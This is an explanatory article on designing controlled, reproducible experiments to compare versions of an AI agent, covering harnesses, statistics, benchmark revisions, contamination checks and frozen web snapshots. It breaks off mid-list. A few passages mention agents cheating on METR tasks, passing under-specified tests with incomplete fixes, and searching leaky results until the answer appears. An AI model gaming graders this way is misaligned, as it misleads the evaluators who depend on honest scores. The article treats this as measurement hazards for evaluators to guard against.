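# Reproducible experiments for comparing versions of an AI agent

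## What it takes to compare two versions of an agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can search the web, write and execute code, or work through a task over many steps. Developers often revise their agents by switching to a newer model, rewording the instructions, or adding or removing a tool. After each change, they want to know whether the agent improved.

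Suppose a coding agent passes 60 of 100 programming tasks in March. Its developers rewrite the prompt, run the tasks again in April and count 63 passes. The three extra passes may not be due to the new prompt, because much else may have changed between the two runs. Even if nothing else changed, the same agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another.

### Agents, runs and versions

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, does the rest. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define the harness to include the tools and how they are presented to the model, memory handling, permission rules, and policies for retries, timeouts and stopping. *MedicalHarness* (2026) formally defines a harness as three procedures: one selects the text the model receives at each turn, another carries out the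 model's actions and updates the record, and the last ends the episode. An agent is then a pair of one model and one harness. The environment, meaning whatever the agent reads or acts on, and the criteria for success are outside that pair, as *When Agents Fail* (2026) specifies.

A run of the coding agent typically starts when the harness opens a clean container (an isolated software environment) that holds a program with a bug. The harness sends the model the task, some general instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to use a tool, say to open a file. The harness executes the request and adds the file's contents to the conversation. The model's next requests might be to edit the code and then run the tests. This continues until the model reports that the task is finished or the run reaches a limit on time or turns. A grader, which may be a program, another model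 or a person, then scores the run.

What a grader should check depends on the agent's task. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run by announcing that the flight is booked. The grader should ignore the announcement and check whether the database contains a reservation. A forecasting agent leaves no such end state to inspect, so the grader scores its final answer, a probability.

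A version is one exact combination of model, harness and settings, and changing any of them makes a new version. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) likewise treats prompt formats and inference settings as part of what an evaluation measures. The differences between versions can be large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5's scores on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, which were 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent.

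An agent in production can also change while its model name stays the same. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour, and added a line to the prompt that capped the length of replies. The API that other developers use to reach the same models was unaffected.

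### What else may have changed

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* divides an evaluation into the benchmark setup and the access to the model, and finds that each involves enough choices to make any two scores hard to compare. For the coding agent, a difference in scores could come from the tasks, the websites or packages it used, the machine, the model behind the provider's interface, the grader, or chance.

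Tasks change because their maintainers repair them. In May 2026 the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line work, fixed 28 of its 89 tasks, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained about 12 points, according to Terminal-Bench (2026). Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* sorts the faults into outside software that had changed since the benchmark's release, resource limits too tight for valid solutions to finish, and instructions that did not match the tests. A developer who compared a score on the repaired tasks with an older score on the unrepaired ones could have seen four times the gain in the example without changing the agent. The repairs affected the ranking of agents much less. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents on both editions and found a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order.

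The machine can affect the results even when the tasks stay the same. Engineers at Anthropic describe containers that shut down when memory use spikes briefly, ending runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

The model is harder to track, because most developers reach it over the internet, and the model name they specify may be an alias for whatever version the provider currently serves. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose identifier "deepseek-chat" has stayed available since May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, the chance of a change in any one month is about 7%. The changes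 were very unevenly spread, however. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none, and 34 of the 37 were on open-weight models, which anyone may download and host. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware.

Graders can be wrong, and fixing them can change scores. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after a researcher fixed the grading and some faulty tasks and moved the model to a less restrictive harness.

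Chance is the one factor that nobody can remove. A model normally picks each word by a weighted random draw. Developers can reduce the randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero. Outputs still vary at that setting, for instance because of how a provider batches requests, according to NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an AI measurement network of nine countries and the European Union.

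### Changing one thing at a time

A controlled experiment deals with this list by holding every item on it constant except the one in question. If both prompts face the same tasks in the same environment, on the same machine, with the same model and grader, then none of those can explain a difference in score. Only the prompt and chance remain, and repeated runs show how large chance is. For the coding agent this makes the March score nearly useless. Its developers should keep the old prompt and run it again in April alongside the new one. (If the agent reads the web, they also need a stored copy of it.)

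Anthropic's engineers made this kind of comparison with a prompt line that capped the length of replies. The line had passed several weeks of internal testing. They later removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They could attribute the drop to the line because it was what differed between the versions. The original evaluations had not detected the harm, and controlling the comparison more tightly would not have fixed that.

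The CORE-Bench repair, by contrast, changed the grader, tasks and harness together, so the two published scores cannot show how much of the 53-point gain came from each. That was enough to establish that the 42% score was badly wrong, but it would not be enough to decide which harness to ship.

The one factor that changes may have several parts. *MedicalHarness* compares whole harnesses, keeping the tasks, environments, model checkpoint, serving software, context window, deadline and random seeds fixed. Each harness runs as released, with its own prompts, tool formats and retry rules. Any difference in score can therefore be attributed only to the harness as a whole, and finding which parts caused it takes further experiments.

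A result also holds only for the conditions that the experimenters kept fixed. Li and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same 63 Terminal-Bench tasks in several harnesses. Claude passed 36 tasks and GPT 31 in the OpenHands harness, but in PI, Claude passed 19 and GPT 38. A team that replaced GPT with Claude would therefore see a modest improvement in OpenHands and a large drop in PI. Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. Experimenters can run every model in one disclosed harness, or run every model in every harness and report how much of the variation models and harnesses each contribute. The first design takes fewer runs and is enough for a team that has settled on its harness, provided the team does not expect the ranking to hold in other harnesses.

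Using the same prompt for both models can put the new one at a disadvantage, because the prompt may suit the old model better. NAAIMES asks for identical graders and scoring criteria in every comparison, but lets prompts and settings differ when the aim is to find the best that each model can do. The experiment then compares two complete versions, each with its own prompt, so the developers can't attribute an improvement to the model alone.

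### Repeating, reproducing and comparing

Repeating a run means giving the same version the same question again under unchanged conditions. In metrology, the science of measurement, JCGM's international vocabulary defines a *repeatability condition of measurement*, which requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with the repeats close together in time. The scatter among such repeats measures chance variation.

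In *Artifact Review and Badging*, the ACM, the main professional society for computing, calls a result reproducible when an independent group can obtain it with the original authors' materials, and replicable when the group can obtain it with materials it made itself. Reproducing an agent's result takes careful records. NAAIMES asks evaluators to log the model version, the provider, the exact state of the code and every relevant setting. Its guide formally excludes agents but considers the practices applicable to many agent evaluations. Even these records may not be enough. Abraham and Bucknall point out that a fixed random seed reduces variation within one snapshot of a model but doesn't guarantee that the provider still serves that snapshot.

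Comparing two versions of an agent means deliberately changing the version while keeping all other conditions the same. This is easier than reproduction in one respect. Because the comparison measures the difference between two scores, it can be sound even if no outsider could obtain the same absolute scores. If the other conditions change, the team has to run the old version again. Terminal-Bench now marks such changes in its version numbers, where a new first digit means that the tasks or environment have changed and earlier runs need redoing.

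### Pass rate, Brier score and confidence interval

The pass rate is the share of tasks, or of runs, that the grader marks as solved. When each task is run several times, developers can pool the runs. If an agent attempts three tasks four times each and passes 4, 2 and 0 times, its pass rate is 6/12, or 50%. Anthropic describes two variants: pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For an agent that passes a task 75% of the time, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, while pass^3 is 0.75³, about 42%. Pass@k suits a coding tool, where one good attempt may be enough, and pass^k suits a customer-service agent, which has to get it right every time.

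Forecasting agents need another measure, because a forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong by itself. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

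The sum is 0.49, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.163. Lower scores are better. Perfect forecasts score 0, and an agent that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Large errors weigh heavily in the score. If a revised agent had forecast 0.4 on the last question and kept its other forecasts the same, it would have scored 0.097.

A confidence interval shows how far chance may have moved a score. For a pass rate p on n tasks, with one run each, the usual 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If a team drew many new sets of 100 tasks from the same source and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the agent's true rate. For 60 passes in 100, the interval runs from 50% to 70%, and for 63 passes, from 54% to 72%. If the two counts are independent, the interval for the three-point difference runs from about −10 to +16 points, so the new prompt may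 have helped, done nothing or done harm.

The same arithmetic applies to published results. Claude's lead of five tasks in OpenHands is 8 points, give or take 17, so it could be luck. GPT's lead in PI is 30 points, give or take 17, which is hard to attribute to chance. The experiment by Li and colleagues is therefore good evidence that the gap between the models depends on the harness, but weak evidence that Claude is ahead in OpenHands.

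Small task sets can detect large improvements. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. A rise from 12 passes in 40 to 28 in 40 is a gain of 40 points, give or take 20, so 40 tasks are enough to show that the agent improved. Narrowing the margin to 3 points, the size of the gain in the example, would take about 2,000 tasks per version by this formula. Comparing the two versions task by task can reduce that number, since both then face the same easy and hard tasks.

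## Using the same questions, and replacing them when they expire

A task-by-task comparison only works if both versions attempt the same tasks. Some tasks are harder than others, so a different mix moves the score even when the agent has not changed. Suppose the coding agent passes 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones:

| Agent | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Expected passes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
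| Original | 50, passes 90% | 50, passes 30% | 45 + 15 = 60 |
| Original | 55, passes 90% | 45, passes 30% | 49.5 + 13.5 = 63 |
| Worse at both kinds | 70, passes 85% | 30, passes 25% | 59.5 + 7.5 = 67 |

Replacing five hard tasks with easy ones lets the unchanged agent pass three more tasks, which is the whole gain its developers hoped to attribute to their new prompt. With 70 easy tasks, an agent that has become worse at both easy and hard tasks still gets the highest score in the table.

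American education officials faced a version of this problem in the 1980s. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of US pupils to track changes in attainment. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that the 1986 results suggested a substantial fall in reading among 9- and 17-year-olds and a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. Most members of an expert panel blamed changes in the test's design and administration, but one member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, argued that the declines were real (Education Week, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, 1988).

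*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, a longer analysis by Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), concluded that the apparent fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. By their estimate, reading had declined slightly at every age, and it had recovered by 1988, so Chall may have been partly right. Education Week (1990) quotes the maxim that closes their report: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Zwick (1992) wrote that the episode had made NAEP much more cautious about changes that look insubstantial. For an agent, this means keeping the wording of each question and the instructions around it the same, as well as the list of questions.

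### How a question set is built and filtered

A team that fixes its questions will use them for months, so it has reason to choose them carefully. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting and research agents, has described how it chose the questions for its benchmark Bench to the Future (BTF). BTF tests pastcasting, in which agents forecast questions that have already resolved, using only information from before a set date. Each question comes with a stored collection of web pages, so the agents cannot look up the answer.

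The first edition had 299 questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote the questions for the second. The process started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. One agent read each text, searched the web and proposed up to seven rough questions. Another rewrote each question with precise rules for deciding the answer, which produced 14,073 drafts. Further agents graded every draft on quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could later establish the outcome. Only drafts with the top grade on all three were kept. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one draft in nine.

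Agents also determined the outcomes, in January 2026. Three of them worked on every question, and a fourth, running a different model, broke ties. An expert forecaster then checked 100 questions by hand and found that three should have been annulled and the agents had resolved four wrongly. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions are flawed and about 5% of the recorded outcomes are wrong. These estimates are fairly imprecise because the sample was only 100 questions, and their interval for wrong outcomes runs from 1.6% to 9.8%.

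Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, cut the set to 1,417 questions for the second edition, BTF-2. They dropped questions with ambiguous rules, doubtful outcomes, mismatched dates, or answers that people could have known before the question was posed. This small cut seems to have changed the scores. Bosse and colleagues had reported a Brier score of 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro, while Liptay and colleagues list what appear to be the same forecasts at 0.138 on the smaller set. If no outcome was recoded in between, the 82 discarded questions averaged about 0.065, so they were much easier than the rest. Liptay and colleagues report that the smallest difference between agents that BTF-2 can detect is 0.004, the same size as this shift.

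For each question, the published dataset gives the resolution rules, some background, a dossier of research, the dates of the permitted research window, and the outcome with an explanation. A Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing which questions produced it. FutureSearch reports that about 27% of the questions in this dataset resolved yes, so an agent that did no research and answered 27% every time would get a Brier score of about 0.20. On a set with equal numbers of yes and no outcomes, the best constant answer would score 0.25.

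The third edition, BTF-3, has changed size while keeping its name:

| Edition | Questions | When agents forecast from |
|---|---|---|
| BTF | 299 | 2025 |
| BTF-2 | 1,417, cut from 1,499 | October 2025 |
| BTF-3, earlier count | 1,907 (1,515 yes/no, 392 numeric) | Late April or May 2026 |
| BTF-3, later count | 2,386 (2,015 yes/no, 371 numeric) | Late April or May 2026 |

The earlier count comes from Epoch AI, which republishes the results, and the later one from FutureSearch's leaderboard. Because the number of numeric questions fell, FutureSearch must have removed or reclassified some questions while adding others. An agent's score on the 1,907 questions therefore can't be treated as a partial score on the 2,386.

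The mix of question types can change which agent leads. FutureSearch scores numeric questions with a ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to forecasts spread over many possible values, and counts each one three times. Claude Opus 4.8 does better than GPT-6 Astra on yes/no questions (0.130 against 0.137) and worse on numeric ones (0.135 against 0.130). Numeric questions now carry about 36% of the total weight, and Opus 4.8 is slightly ahead overall. If they carried more than roughly 58%, GPT-6 Astra would be ahead with the same forecasts. The overall gap is small enough to be due to chance, and its small size makes it more sensitive to the choice of questions.

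Comparisons across editions are even weaker. FutureSearch's best forecaster, which combines several agent runs, scored 0.119 on BTF-2 and 0.116 on BTF-3. The difference may be due to a better forecaster, easier questions, or the numeric questions. Teams can avoid some of this confusion by numbering each revision of the set, as Terminal-Bench does, and recording the number with every score.

Missing runs can also change the set of questions unintentionally. In the BTF-2 experiments, technical failures left some agents without forecasts on some questions. Liptay and colleagues therefore rescored agents on the 1,367 questions that all the agents in one comparison had completed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score moved from 0.143 to 0.141, and GPT-5.4's from 0.151 to 0.152. Dropping 50 questions widened the gap between the two from 0.008 to 0.011.

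A newer model can score lower than an older one even when the questions stay the same. FutureSearch's Deep Research Bench has 169 web-research tasks, each with its own store of pages. On the June 2026 leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.502 and the older Opus 4.6 scored 0.553, both at high reasoning effort. FutureSearch doesn't explain the gap, but if both models attempted the full set, a change in the mix of tasks would not account for it. The newer model may have done less research, since its listed cost was $0.35 against $0.53 and its estimated running time was a third shorter. The harness may also suit older models better, because FutureSearch tuned its agents' prompt and tools against this benchmark. Testing either explanation would require another experiment.

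### Contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data contained the answers. The risk is easy to see in pastcasting because every question has a date. The BTF-2 questions resolved between October and December 2025, so a model whose training data ends before October cannot have learned the outcomes. Claude Opus 4.7's training data runs to January 2026, and Liptay and colleagues report that its BTF-2 forecasts "did appear to be using knowledge" from after October. They restricted their main comparison to models with earlier cutoffs.

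A question set can therefore expire for one comparison and still be usable for another. BTF-2 is unsuitable for deciding whether to move from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, because the answers may be in only the newer model's training data. A team can still use it to choose between two prompts for Opus 4.6.

BTF-3 raised the same worry about Claude Opus 5, whose training data runs to May 2026, when many of the questions begin. FutureSearch ran four checks before publishing the model's score. It also measured the cutoffs of three other models, whose makers publish none. When asked for their cutoffs, two gave dates that were months off and the third never answered, so FutureSearch asked the models about events with known dates and required them to answer "UNKNOWN" rather than guess.

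For the recall probes, FutureSearch asked Opus 5 to choose the winners of May 2026 events such as the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision. The model got none of five right and also missed the winner of April's Masters golf tournament. Five questions are so few that a model that knew 45% of such results would still miss all five about one time in twenty. But major sports results get far more coverage than most of the political and regulatory outcomes in a set like this, so a model that has not learned who won the Derby is less likely to have learned what happened to an obscure bill.

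FutureSearch also checked whether Opus 5's lead over other models was largest on questions that resolved close to its cutoff, as would be expected if it had absorbed outcomes. The lead was smaller on questions that resolved within days of late May than on those that resolved six weeks later. This is probably the most informative of the four checks, because it uses the actual forecasts and could detect knowledge too faint for the model to recall when asked.

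The confidence audit checked for an excess of near-certain forecasts. Opus 5 made fewer forecasts with at least 98% certainty than most of the other models. It was never nearly certain and correct on a question where every other model disagreed. This is evidence that it did not clearly remember the outcomes, but a vague memory might only move a forecast from 40% to 55%, which the audit would not detect.

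In the trace audit, FutureSearch read the records of the questions on which Opus 5 beat the other models by the widest margins. Every source that mattered to the forecast dated from before the question and was available to all the models. A sample of Opus 5's searches contained no terms that only became relevant later. Opus 5 won most of these questions by doubting that something would happen by a deadline. An agent can be influenced by something it never writes down, so a clean record is weaker evidence than a suspicious one would be.

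The checks make it unlikely that Opus 5 learned many of the answers in training, but FutureSearch says it cannot rule out a subtler advantage. A model trained on news from spring 2026 can search more effectively because its training covered the main people and active disputes, even if it didn't cover the outcomes. Training cutoffs on the leaderboard range from June 2025 to May 2026, so this advantage may affect every comparison between models on it. It does not affect a comparison between two prompts for the same model.

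Coding tasks have no resolution date, so their makers need other ways to check for contamination. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, keeps most of its software tasks private and can compare a model's results with and without the public ones. It reports results as a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) reports that removing the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects that the drop mostly illustrates how much a few tasks can affect the result, although it looks like contamination. Nearly all of the drop came from five public tasks about optimising machine-learning code, which Opus 4.6 seems to be good at in general, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

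### Faulty questions and saturation

OpenAI has withdrawn its support for two well-known coding benchmarks, first SWE-bench Verified and then SWE-bench Pro. Both take tasks from the history of real software projects. The agent has to add a feature or fix a bug so that the code passes tests the agent cannot see, without breaking what already worked. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says the company found design faults and contamination in SWE-bench Verified, concluded that it no longer gave a meaningful signal, and encouraged others to move to SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and retracted the recommendation.

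The audit began with an automated filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times with access to the code, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so the counts exclude any faults it missed.

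OpenAI describes four kinds of fault. Some tests require details of the solution that the task never specified, and some task descriptions omit requirements that the tests enforce. Either fault can cause good work to fail. Some descriptions point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers marked this last fault as the main one in 9.4% of the whole set.

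These faults inflate scores as well as lowering them. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the best model failed only about 20% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, the model passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the set. When a team compares two versions, tasks that both always fail or both always pass only shrink the measured difference. If 30% of the tasks are like that, a 10-point improvement on the rest shows up as 7 points. Tests that check too little do more damage, because they can give a higher score to a version that has become careless.

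A task suite is saturated when agents pass nearly all of it. If one version passes 97 of 100 tasks, the next can gain at most three, and some of those may be broken. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite and doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more. By February, METR (2026) was describing the larger suite as nearly saturated. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

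With few hard tasks left, the estimates depend more on the statistical method. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its model, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. It also found that other reasonable curves would lower recent horizons by up to 35%. In one test, METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, because the fitted curve became steeper. A team whose scores depend this much on the statistical method needs harder questions.

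### Linking old scores to new ones

When the question set changes, as with any other change in conditions, it is best to run the old version again on the new questions, so that nobody has to assume how the two sets compare in difficulty. This is only possible while the old version still runs. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before when it enlarged its suite. Some models were no longer publicly available, some of the oldest would have needed a substantially different harness, and others were too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. METR ran two models on the new tasks shortly before their providers withdrew them.

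A developer who relies on a hosted model should therefore run the current version on both sets while the provider still offers it. Zwick and colleagues recommended a similar overlap for NAEP, with new questions used for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

A team can also carry some of the old questions into the new set and compare versions on those alone. This works even when the old version is no longer available, provided the team kept the old version's score on each question. But old questions have had the most time to reach training data, and if the new model has learned them, it will look more capable than it is. A team that retired its set because of contamination therefore cannot safely use questions from it to link the two sets.

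Item response theory uses the shared questions to put everything else on one scale. It is a family of statistical models, developed for human tests, that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write a basic form of it as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

where p is the chance that an agent passes a question, α is the agent's ability, θ is the question's difficulty, and β sets how quickly the odds of success fall as difficulty rises. The logarithm is the natural one. With β set to 1, the left side is simply ability minus difficulty. An agent has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability, a 73% chance on a question one unit easier, and a 27% chance on a question one unit harder.

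Suppose a team carries 40 questions from an old set into a new one. Version A, which no longer runs, passed half of the old set, including 20 of those 40 questions. Version B passes 29 of the 40 and half of the questions that are new. To simplify the arithmetic, this example assumes that the shared questions are all equally difficult, and that the new questions are as difficult as each other.

1. The scale has no natural zero, so set the difficulty of the shared questions to 0. Version A passes half of them, which makes its ability 0 as well.
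2. Version B passes 29 and fails 11. Its ability is log(29/11), or about 1.
3. Version B passes half of the new questions, so their difficulty equals its ability, about 1.
4. Version A's chance on a new question is therefore 1/(1 + e¹), or about 27%.

The results on the shared questions show that B is better and that the new questions are harder, even though each version scored 50% on the questions found only in its own set. The estimate is rough. Version B's pass rate on 40 questions is 73%, give or take 14 points, and this uncertainty alone puts A's expected pass rate on the new questions between 14% and 41%. More shared questions would narrow the range. The model also assumes that a question that is hard for one agent is hard for another, and a new tool that solves only certain kinds of question would break that assumption.

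METR's time horizon is a form of item response theory that uses human working time as a proxy for difficulty. If a task takes a person time t and the agent's horizon is h, METR's formula gives the agent's chance of success as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). With β equal to 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon passes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon expresses ability in hours and minutes. New tasks can be placed on the same scale once a person has been timed doing them, even if the new suite shares no tasks with the old one.

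The January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, shows how well such a scale survives a change of tasks. METR went from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it also updated the definitions or human times of 53 others. It removed or changed tasks mainly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was wrong, or agents could easily cheat on them. METR gives the estimates before and after, in minutes:

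| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 release) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals are wide. GPT-5's horizon was about 16 times GPT-4's on the old suite and about 59 times on the new one, although neither model had changed. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of horizons fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

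METR had also changed the software that runs its evaluations, so it had to separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks. It ran five models on the old tasks in both the old and the new software. The switch explained a fairly small share of the changes, and most came from the tasks and from chance. METR had no new estimates for the period before 2023, so it joined the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new figures for later models. The long-run doubling time was 196 days, the same as before. Both trend lines use the same three early points, which makes the agreement less reassuring.

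The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. People with the right skills had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated the times for the rest. When Nguyen and Fithian used the data to estimate how difficulty rises with human time, they found almost no increase between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

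METR revised the measure again in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes far longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports a doubling time of about 110 days and notes that most of the human times are estimates. The drop from January's figure of 131 days does not show that progress has sped up, because the tasks have changed again.

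The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, applies item response theory to many benchmarks. Models that have been run on several of the benchmarks link them, much as shared questions link two question sets. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index does not tie ability to an outside measure such as human time. This lets it combine very different benchmarks, but a point on the index does not correspond to any everyday unit. The index can place a new model among older ones that were run on different benchmarks. It is less help to a developer who has changed only a prompt, because the new version can't be placed on the scale until it has been run on some of the index's benchmarks.

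## Freezing the environment the agent works in

An agent that researches on the web can score differently from one month to the next, even if neither the agent nor the questions have changed, because changes to the web change the task. For example, one task in FutureSearch's Deep Research Bench asks for the total number of medical-device recalls that the US Food and Drug Administration has classified as Class II. Between two runs, the total may rise, the page that gives it may disappear, or someone may publish an article with the figure in its headline.

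In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured how quickly search results change. Every two days, starting in September 2026, they used four commercial search services to look up 150 prediction-market questions. In the second round, 71% of the web addresses returned for a question were new, and in every later round more than 40% were. Some of this turnover occurred because a language model planned the queries afresh each time, so the web itself changes more slowly than these figures suggest. Even so, an agent rerun a week later would probably read many different pages.

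The choice of search service matters as well. Only one in five of the addresses came from more than one of the four services. When Tao and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each service's results, its final Brier scores ranged from 0.212 to 0.255. The scores of four models from different developers, all reading the same results, differed by only 0.027. Serper accounted for most of the spread between services, and the other three were within 0.006 of each other. A team that changes its model and search service together could easily credit the model with an improvement that came from the search service.

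A frozen environment removes this source of variation. The team takes a snapshot of everything the agent may read and serves that snapshot to every later run. Coding agents need this too, as the Terminal-Bench repairs showed. It matters even more in pastcasting, because the live web contains the outcome the agent is supposed to forecast.

### Why date filters are not enough

The easiest way to recreate an earlier web is to ask a search engine for pages from before a certain date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this on 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each question, they ran 10 to 20 Google queries limited to pages from before the question opened, and fetched about 100 pages. A language model then graded every page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer).

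A third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained strong evidence about the outcome, and for 41%, at least one revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's date filter did worse, at 81% and 55%. The model's grades are reasonably trustworthy, since they matched human annotators' labels for 76% of the 134 pages the annotators checked and were usually a neighbouring grade for the rest.

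A page with an old date can leak newer information. A missile-tracking database first published in 2017 passed a filter set to November 2021, although its owners had kept adding launches through 2023. The text of a 2016 article contained nothing new, but a box of related articles beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. Another page listed its last update as 2020 but said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also leak an answer by leaving something out. When the question was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 that listed no war.

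Older cutoffs leak more because pages have had longer to change. About 46% of the pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025. Pastcasting only recent questions reduces leakage but still leaves a lot of it.

El Lahib and colleagues measured how leakage affects scores by having gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model, forecast 93 of the questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly. The difference between these scores exaggerates the usual effect, because the experiment used only questions with at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model read the leaking pages without any clean ones.

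Tao and colleagues made a more realistic comparison. They had recorded search results while their questions were still open. After the outcomes were known, they repeated the same queries for 60 questions with each service's date filter switched on, and Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast from both sets of results:

| Search results | Questions with the outcome all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded before the outcome | 10% | 0.224 |
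| Serper, filtered by date afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, filtered by date afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered by date afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% in the first row is mostly false alarms and results that were already public, so the other percentages are too high by roughly that much. Exa's filter removed every page Exa had dated after the cutoff but let through undated pages, which made up 61% of its results. The improvements with Tavily and Exa are statistically significant, but Serper's could be due to chance.

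Leakage on this scale would hide most real differences between versions, and it can also favour the wrong version. If the search results contain the answer, the agent's surest way to score well is to keep searching until it finds it. A revised prompt that only made the agent search more would then look like an improvement in forecasting.

### How RetroSearch works

FutureSearch stores the pages themselves. Its RetroSearch system supplies both the Bench to the Future questions and Deep Research Bench. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Bench*, describe how it works:

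1. When FutureSearch writes a task, a program searches for background on the subject, uses what it finds to generate more specific searches, and expands each of those in the same way. For a task about notable cybersecurity incidents, it might look for major ransomware attacks and then for annual security reports. FutureSearch scrapes and stores the pages that these searches find.
2. Later, during a run, the agent sends a query. RetroSearch passes it to Google through Serper, so this part of the search is live.
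3. RetroSearch looks up each result in its store, and in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It discards any result for which it has no saved copy.
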